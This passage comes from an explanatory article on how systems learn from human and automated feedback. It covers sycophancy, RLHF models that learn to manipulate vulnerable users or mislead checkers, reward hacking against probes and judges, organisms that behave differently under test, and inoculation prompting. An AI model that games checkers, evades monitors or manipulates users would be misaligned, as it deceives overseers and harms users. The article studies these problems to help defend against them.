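People may create these loops because they intend praise as communication, not as a reward to be collected. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compares two assumptions a teacher could make about a learner. A reward-maximising learner treats a biscuit as something to collect as often as possible. A learner that treats feedback as communication takes the biscuit as a sign that its last action was right, and has no reason to repeat the action just to get another.

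The second kind of learner can use Bayes' rule to work out what the teacher wants:

$$P(\pi^*\mid h) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the behaviour the teacher has in mind, $h$ is the history of the lesson, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Suppose a dog thinks it equally likely that its owner wants it on the path or in the garden, and expects the owner to give the right verdict 90% of the time. If the owner praises a step onto the path, the dog's estimate of the probability that the path is right rises from 50% to 90%. A second praise raises it to about 99%, and further praise barely changes it.

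To find out which learner people have in mind, Ho and colleagues showed 39 people a garden of nine squares, with four squares of flowerbed and a path leading to a house. Participants watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could add up the feedback for a loop in which a dog walks most of the way along the path, cuts back through the flowers and starts again.

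The loop earned an average of +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave it a positive total. This does not seem to be because they thought dogs would mind the scolding more than they would enjoy the praise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), a fuller account of the experiment by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reports that 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing.

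Ho and colleagues tested 80 more people to see whether biscuits and shocks encourage people to think of payment, while praise and scolding encourage them to think of communication. Half used a scale with only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used one with only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Almost the same number in each group created a positive cycle, 36 of 40 with physical feedback and 35 of 40 with words.

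Teachers can't notice a loop if they only see separate dogs take single steps, so the second experiment of 2015 had 37 people teach one dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. Participants gave less praise for correct steps as training went on, and some seemed to be weaning the dog off rewards. Even so, 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total, with an average of +0.67. The dog's movements were fixed in advance, so participants could not discover that scolding it harder would help. The 2019 experiments also included learners that responded to the feedback, and Ho and colleagues report a strong bias towards communication across all of them.

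These results are good evidence that people do not design their feedback for a learner that maximises long-term reward. They do not rule out that people design it for a learner that maximises only the reward from the next verdict, because such a learner behaves much like one that treats the verdict as information. This similarity may be why TAMER works as well as it does.

But 16 of the 39 participants in the 2019 analysis fit neither account. They mostly judged the square the dog stepped onto, and praised the dog for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house. A short-sighted learner taught this way would stay out of the flowers, but might never reach the door because it would get similar praise for walking in either direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were teaching "stay on the path" first and planned to teach the rest later.

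In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in how people regard punishment of other people. Participants expected a harmless punishment that clearly communicated disapproval to be as effective as a harmful one.

### Feedback that depends on the current policy

People can also judge an output by comparing it with how the learner usually behaves. A teacher might praise a beginner for a clumsy attempt and criticise an expert for the same thing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) showed experimentally that people's numerical feedback depends on the learner's current policy, and introduced Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), an algorithm designed to learn from such feedback.

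COACH treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over the policy's average return. Suppose a robot is learning to follow a person, and its behaviour is worth 2 points on average. Moving roughly in the right direction is worth 5, so its advantage is +3 and it deserves praise. Once the robot's average reaches 8, the same movement has an advantage of −3 and deserves a scolding. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) lists this change from praise to blame among the teaching strategies COACH supports.

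COACH's update is the policy gradient with the person's verdict in place of the calculated advantage. A method that estimates one fixed value for each action struggles with the robot's movement, because the +3 and the −3 average to zero. COACH uses each verdict when it arrives and needs no lasting estimate of the action's value.

Silence also affects TAMER and COACH differently. In Knox and Stone's maze, a step without feedback counted as a reward of zero, so if a trainer stopped praising a correct action, the model's prediction for it would fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to neural networks, notes that TAMER's treatment of feedback can make a learner forget what it has learned. In COACH, a step without feedback leaves the policy unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues report that COACH converges to a local optimum (a policy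 that no small change would improve) if the feedback does depend on the policy in this way. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

However, real feedback doesn't match the advantage exactly. The advantage always averages zero over the policy's own choices, so a trainer who followed it would give equal amounts of praise and blame. Almost all of the 46 trainers that Knox and Stone examined gave more praise than blame. If the surplus were the same for every action, it would not change the average update, but it would reinforce whatever the learner tried. The policy could then settle too early, as in training on accepted answers alone.

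### Buttons that reject a recommendation

A "Dislike" on a video has a fairly clear meaning, but the system may hardly learn from it. In the Mozilla Foundation study *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. From December 2021 to June 2022, the volunteers shared 567,880,195 recommendations, according to an extract in infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022).

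The extension added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. A machine-learning model then classified later recommendations as similar to the rejected videos or not. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* calls the frequency of similar recommendations the "bad recommendation rate". Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

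Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the buttons had limited effects. But the measure assumes that someone who rejects a video wants fewer like it. A person might dislike one badly made news report without wanting less news, and then the system would be right to keep recommending similar videos.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* reports a much larger effect. The researchers filled an account's recommendations with videos on one topic, then tried different ways of removing them. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because repeatedly rejecting a whole topic gives the system a clearer signal than rejecting one video, and the homepage may respond more than other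 parts of the site. The same researchers surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% did not know the button existed.

One reason for a weak response is that retrieval, the first stage of many recommenders, learns only from what people liked. Retrieval picks hundreds of candidates from a huge catalogue for a later stage to rank. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) added a penalty to the retrieval stage of a Google short-form content platform with billions of users. The penalty has the same form as in unlikelihood training, so it shrinks as the model becomes less likely to pick the unwanted item. They decided against ordinary negative rewards because the gradient can grow without limit as an item's probability approaches zero, and most items in a very large catalogue have probabilities near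 zero.

The study measured the effect on real users and ran 2,000 simulations in which a user watched 50 items and then either disliked the last one or did not. Everything else was identical, so any difference in the next recommendations came from the dislike.

| How retrieval used dislikes | Homepage dislike rate, real users | Similar content after a dislike, simulation | Same creator after a dislike, simulation |
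|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Baseline | No change | No change |
| Removed disliked items from the history | −0.84% | – | – |
| As information about the user only | −0.34% (not significant) | −22.7% | −22.8% |
| As information and as a penalty | −2.44% | −60.8% | −64.1% |

In the simulation, the same dislike had no effect on one version of the system and a large effect on another, which shows that the problem lay in the learner. The change for real users was much smaller, partly because later stages of the system already responded to dislikes and partly because few people press the button. Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%. The number of people who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%, which suggests that the fall in dislikes was not simply due to dissatisfied people leaving.

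Skipping a video is a much more common but less clear form of rejection. Wang and colleagues also penalised skipped items and found that their measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* that negative feedback of all kinds is so much more common than positive feedback that it can obscure the positive feedback. Human trainers cause the opposite problem by giving too much praise.

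A more recent system, described in *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classifies the reasons for people's negative feedback on videos. On a commercial video platform, it reduced the rate of fast skips by 9.4% and increased average viewing time by 6.2%. Neither figure by itself shows that people got what they wanted, since videos that are merely harder to stop watching would produce the same changes.

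### Chat assistants that learn from approval

With chat assistants, more of the problem lies in people's verdicts. People often like replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic, flattering users or supporting their opinions at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data used in training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose.

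OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made it noticeably sycophantic, and began to reverse the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong, but a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to give one.

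OpenAI's checks before the release had mostly relied on similar evidence. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unclear exactly how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

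Later experiments suggest that users would not have corrected the problem on their own. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies higher and were more willing to use the model again.

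A model can also learn to treat users differently according to how they will react. Williams and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on ratings from simulated users, played by other models. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

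A small minority of vulnerable users is enough for manipulation to raise a model's average score. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.5 points from any user, while a manipulative one earns 1 point from the vulnerable 2% and −1 from the rest. Manipulating everyone earns an average of −0.96, but manipulating only the vulnerable users and being honest with the rest earns 0.51, slightly more than being honest with everyone. Penalties from the other 98% do not protect the vulnerable users, because a model that can tell the groups apart never manipulates the 98%. The average rating rises by only 0.01, so a developer who monitors it would probably not notice.

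Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became more subtle. Their users were simulated, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often that happens in commercial systems.

All of these users were judging whether they liked a reply, but Wen and colleagues studied people who were trying to judge whether an answer was correct. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), they trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for learning from people's preferences. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer and compared the verdicts with the truth.

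The training made answers more convincing but not more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programming problems. On the questions, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the tests people tended to try.

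The models had changed which errors they made, and the new errors were harder to spot in the time available, even though the people checking were no less careful than before. A developer who measures before training how often people accept wrong answers will therefore underestimate how often they accept them afterwards, and needs to measure it again on the trained model's answers.

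## When systems learn to satisfy an automated checker instead of the task

People who train a system may notice when it starts exploiting their feedback and change how they respond. A fixed automated checker does not adjust, so a system can keep exploiting any weakness in it, as the Road Runner learner did with the Blocker.

### Digital organisms that stood still for a test

This can happen even without a reward or a learning rule. In digital evolution, small programs copy themselves with occasional random mutations and compete for resources such as processing time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers in the field, including one from Charles Ofria, who was studying how these programs cope with high mutation rates.

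An organism could copy itself faster if it performed certain tasks, and Ofria wanted to exclude this effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates should therefore never have risen. They stayed level at first but later began to climb.

Because the test environment always supplied the same inputs, organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and copied quickly otherwise.

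This could happen without any organism understanding the test, because mutations are random and occasionally one makes copying depend on a particular input. Suppose that one organism in a million halts on the test inputs, and that elsewhere it makes 1.1 copies for every copy an ordinary organism makes. The test keeps this organism but deletes those that are fast everywhere, which would have been its fastest competitors. Its descendants grow by a factor of 1.1 per generation relative to the ordinary organisms and equal them in number after about 145 generations.

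Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. The test ran only when a mutation occurred, so unmutated copies of an organism that had passed kept its advantage without being tested again.

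Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would otherwise have out-copied its ancestors. This measured the unwanted behaviour where it occurred, instead of predicting it from a separate test.

### Penalties from probes and judges

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on three tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In the coding task, the model could earn the reward for passing the tests without solving the problem. In the medical task, it earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, but also half a point for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In the third task, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts, because the reward weighted detail twice as heavily as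 accuracy.

The researchers did not prompt the model to exploit these flaws or train it to do so beforehand. They used GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question, and repeated every experiment ten times with the training data in a different order each time. The model answered without writing out any reasoning.

The experiments tested two kinds of checker for reward hacking. One was an activation probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a text has some property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the text. The probe for the coding task was trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming. The other checker, a judge, was a much larger language model that read each answer and scored it from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. Its instructions described how the evaluation worked but did not mention the flaw.

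In the coding task, a program that passed the tests earned 3 points, and valid code earned another 0.5. If the checker flagged an answer, the model lost 3 points. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacked answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its original level.

Without a checker, models exploited a flaw in the task in all ten coding runs. With penalties from the probe or the judge, they still did so in most runs. Models trained against the judge ended up slightly better at programming than the original model, and those trained against the probe slightly worse. Both were far behind models trained on a version of the task without the flaw.

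The checkers had also become less accurate. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs that used it. Three other judges, which had played no part in the training, lost between 30% and 34% on the same runs, so switching to a different judge after training would not have been a reliable check.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

To separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of predictable mistakes, Wong and colleagues simulated checkers by randomly reversing some of the true labels. A model cannot learn which hacks such a checker will miss, because the mistakes are random. Simulated checkers with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real checkers of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at improving the model's programming ability.

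With the 90% checker, hacking was also worth less than an honest attempt by the time it usually took hold. A hacked program earned 3.5 points but lost 3 of them nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8 points. By then the model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so an honest attempt was worth about 1.25 points on average, after allowing for the one time in ten that the checker wrongly flagged it.

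The break-even formula for gaming gives the same result once it includes these false flags. The penalty here only cancels the reward for passing the tests, so the size of the reward drops out. If the checker catches a share $d$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability $s$, hacking pays when

$$1-d > s-f$$

For the 90% checker, the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.25, so honest work is the better strategy. If the model solved only 20% of problems, both sides would be 0.10 and the two strategies would be equally good.

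On stored examples from the coding task, the judge caught 67.3% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers, for an accuracy of 85.7%. The left side is then 0.327 and the right side 0.315, so hacking was already slightly better rewarded before the model had adapted to the judge. The probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other answers, making the two sides 0.49 and 0.254. The 90% checker's advantage therefore came partly from catching more hacks rather than from making random mistakes.

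The 70% checker is better evidence that predictable mistakes matter. It wrongly flagged 30% of honest answers, so the two sides are 0.30 and 0.05, and hacking had a clearer advantage than it did under the judge. Yet this checker still did at least as well as the real checkers. So, as with human checkers, accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to how well a checker works during training.

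### How large the penalty should be

Raising the penalty can make up for a checker that misses many hacks, but it also raises the cost of false flags. Using the probe's error rates on the stored examples, the average rewards in the coding task would be:

| Penalty per flag | Hacking | Honest attempts, 35% solved | Honest attempts, 20% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.74 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
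| 6 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

Honest work earns more than hacking once the penalty reaches 6. But a valid program that doesn't attempt the problem would still earn 0.5 points if the probe never flagged it, almost as much as a model that solves 20% of problems earns through honest work.

Wong and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They varied the size of the penalty, how readily the checker flagged an answer, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the checker's score. Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking, and the model learned to hack without first becoming harder to catch. Fewer runs ended up hacking when the penalties in the first 20 training steps were larger relative to the rest of the reward (a correlation of −0.65).

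Larger penalties also gave the model more reason to learn about the checker. In runs with a probe, larger penalties were correlated with larger falls in the probe's scores caused by changes in the model's activations, although this correlation was weaker, at −0.24. When the penalty was at its largest setting and rose with the checker's score, 40% of runs degenerated. The model stopped solving problems and gave useless answers that drew little or no penalty. The average penalty was close to the reward for a correct program, so the reward mainly trained the model to avoid the checker. This is similar to abstention, except that nobody had given the model an option to abstain. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs degenerated, two of them without a checker.

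Even a run with no hacking can damage the checker. In one such run, a more sensitive probe wrongly flagged about 60% of answers at the start and almost none by the end. But when the researchers tested it on stored examples of hacking, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. The probe had become much less likely to catch a hack if one appeared later, even though the run looked like a complete success.

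### Screening, stronger judges and easier problems

Screening makes training ignore flagged answers instead of penalising them, so all the model can gain by lowering the checker's score is the chance to keep a hacked answer's reward. When Wong and colleagues screened answers with a probe, the model's activations did not shift to lower the scores, but the model still learned to hack in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Screening gave no advantage when the checker was a judge.

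Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every hacked answer, but four of ten runs still learned to hack. The labels counted an answer as hacked only if the exploit succeeded and the program was wrong, so failed exploits stayed in the training data, as did correct programs that contained an unnecessary exploit. Those correct programs earned the full reward, so training reinforced the exploit along with the correct code. Penalising hacked answers could have helped, because a penalty also suppresses similar answers.

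Wong and colleagues found that stronger judges worked better, even among four with similar accuracy on the stored examples (85% to 92%). Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the original judge, Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had caught almost the same share of stored hacks. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

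A probe trained on hacked answers from the same task also did well. The researchers trained one on hacked answers from three earlier runs, and when they repeated those runs with it, none led to hacking. It also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but its scores in those runs fell as much as the ordinary probe's. A developer would first have to let a model hack to collect the examples, and probably could not afford to repeat a large training run.

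Making the problems easier reduced hacking without any change to the checker. On the original problems, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start, it hacked in every unmonitored run. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, it hacked in 60% of such runs. Hacking began about 70 steps later on average, and the trained models did slightly better on the same test problems. Doubling the length of training on the easier set hardly changed these results, so the extra correct answers had not merely delayed the hacking.

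Without a checker, a hack always earns the full reward, so even on easy problems it earns more on average than an honest attempt. The difference between easy and hard problems probably comes from how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is a successful hack. If the other 15 fail, the hack receives a rescaled score of about +3.9. If seven of the others are correct, the hack and each correct answer receive +1.0. An early hack is then reinforced less, and the honest solutions are reinforced just as much as the hack.

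### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues combined these changes in the other two tasks. They used easier problems, made the checkers flag more readily, chose a stronger judge, and replaced the probe's penalty with screening.

In the medical task, the original probe did not reduce agreement with patients' wrong suggestions. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2, both to the level of models trained without the flaw. The judge did so with no loss of medical accuracy.

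The biography task was harder for the probe. The table shows the average scores for detail and correctness, each out of 1.

| Training | Detail | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Flawed reward, no checker | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

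The improved judge stopped the model from filling biographies with invented facts, although correctness remained below that of models trained without the flaw. The improved probe achieved little, catching 68% of invented facts in the data used to develop it but only about 30% of the hacked biographies that appeared during training.

A developer could easily have mistaken the hacking for progress. The intended score weighted detail, correctness and writing quality equally, and it rose from 0.96 to 1.46 for the model trained with the flawed reward. The model trained with the improved judge scored 1.25, even though its biographies were almost three times as accurate.

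These experiments used one small model and flaws that the researchers could identify and label. The researchers also used examples from each task to set some of the checkers' thresholds, which a developer facing an unknown flaw could not do. Larger models might find subtler ways to hack. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method completely prevented hacking without reducing performance, though the judge in the medical task came close. They also conclude that better checkers cannot replace a carefully designed task.

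### Keeping reasoning text away from graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a checker can read this text too. Penalising reasoning that a checker flags can remove the text without removing the behaviour it described. A developer can avoid this by not showing the reasoning to any automated grader whose score affects the reward.

OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning text during some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

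### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Penalties and screening both depend on catching bad answers. Inoculation prompting instead leaves the bad answers in the training data and changes the prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour. After training, the developer goes back to ordinary prompts. If a prompt asks for a program that passes only one particular test, writing that program is just following instructions, so the example should be less likely to teach the model to write such programs when nobody asks for them.

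Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by training models to imitate flawed examples. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test but did not solve the problem in general. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model solved more new problems than it had before training, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one about which programming language to avoid, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

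With this method, models also relied less on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreed less with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and were less rude in online debates. Nobody has to label each example as good or bad, but the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for.

The more a prompt made the original model misbehave, the better it tended to work as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined. The softmax formula suggests one reason. If the prompt raises the probability of a bad answer from 0.01 to 0.9, training on that answer raises its logit only about a tenth as much, so the model has less left to learn from the example. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the fifth case some prompts worked well even though none made the original model hack.

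Wichers and colleagues report several weaknesses:

- Small changes in wording could matter a great deal. In the mathematics experiment, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.
- Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when a prompt asked them to, and one of these also followed more harmful requests of other kinds.
- Early results from two of the experiments suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

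### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so a prompt that asks it to hack the checker also makes hacking more common during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added such a prompt while training two models on arithmetic puzzles. The models exploited a flaw in the checker on nearly every training problem but almost never did so once the prompt was removed. However, a model that hacks nearly every training problem gets little practice at solving the puzzles.

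In recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model writes an answer to one prompt, and the update treats it as a response to a different one. For example, the model could answer an ordinary prompt and then learn as though the prompt had allowed hacking. The permissive prompt then has no direct effect on how often the model hacks during training. Azarbal and colleagues report that this reduces gaming without changing the reward. A possible disadvantage is that the model learns from answers it might not have written under the second prompt.

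Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, as described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The paper mainly examines emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. For example, a model that learns to hack programming tests might also become deceptive elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that inoculation prompting substantially reduced this wider misbehaviour in the 2025 experiments.

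Inoculation prompts can present hacking as useful. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) asks the model to exploit flaws so that developers can find them, and calls this aligned behaviour. The paper also tested inoculating models by training them on synthetic documents, but this did not protect them against wider misbehaviour.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that it may leave the unwanted behaviour in the model and only tie it to certain prompts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the method's success to moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the prompts a model normally receives. A test with ordinary prompts would then show little or no misbehaviour, whether the model had lost the behaviour or only linked it to other prompts.

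Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cues. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the training examples. The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the new models gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time without that prompt, but almost every time with it. Some also gave it when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the name returned only with instructions very close to the original.

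These models learned from answers that someone else had written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. When they then asked the trained models unrelated questions with the inoculation prompt included, 11.6% of responses were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Training on its own answers also removed the misbehaviour under prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt or gave the opposite instruction. Using a model's own answers helped a DeepSeek model too, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

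Production training probably uses the model's own answers and includes its reasoning, so the problem may be smaller there than in most of these experiments. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

Other remedies can leave the same kind of hidden behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave widely. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good conversation, and the misbehaviour almost disappeared from standard tests. It was about ten times as common when a prompt asked for the answer in a programming format, though it still appeared in only 0.41% of those responses. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found misbehaviour that appeared only in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

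Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods can be worth using, because they often eliminate misbehaviour under ordinary prompts and make it less common even when a cue is present. But developers who use them also need to test the model with prompts that resemble the training data, including the inoculation prompt and variations on it.
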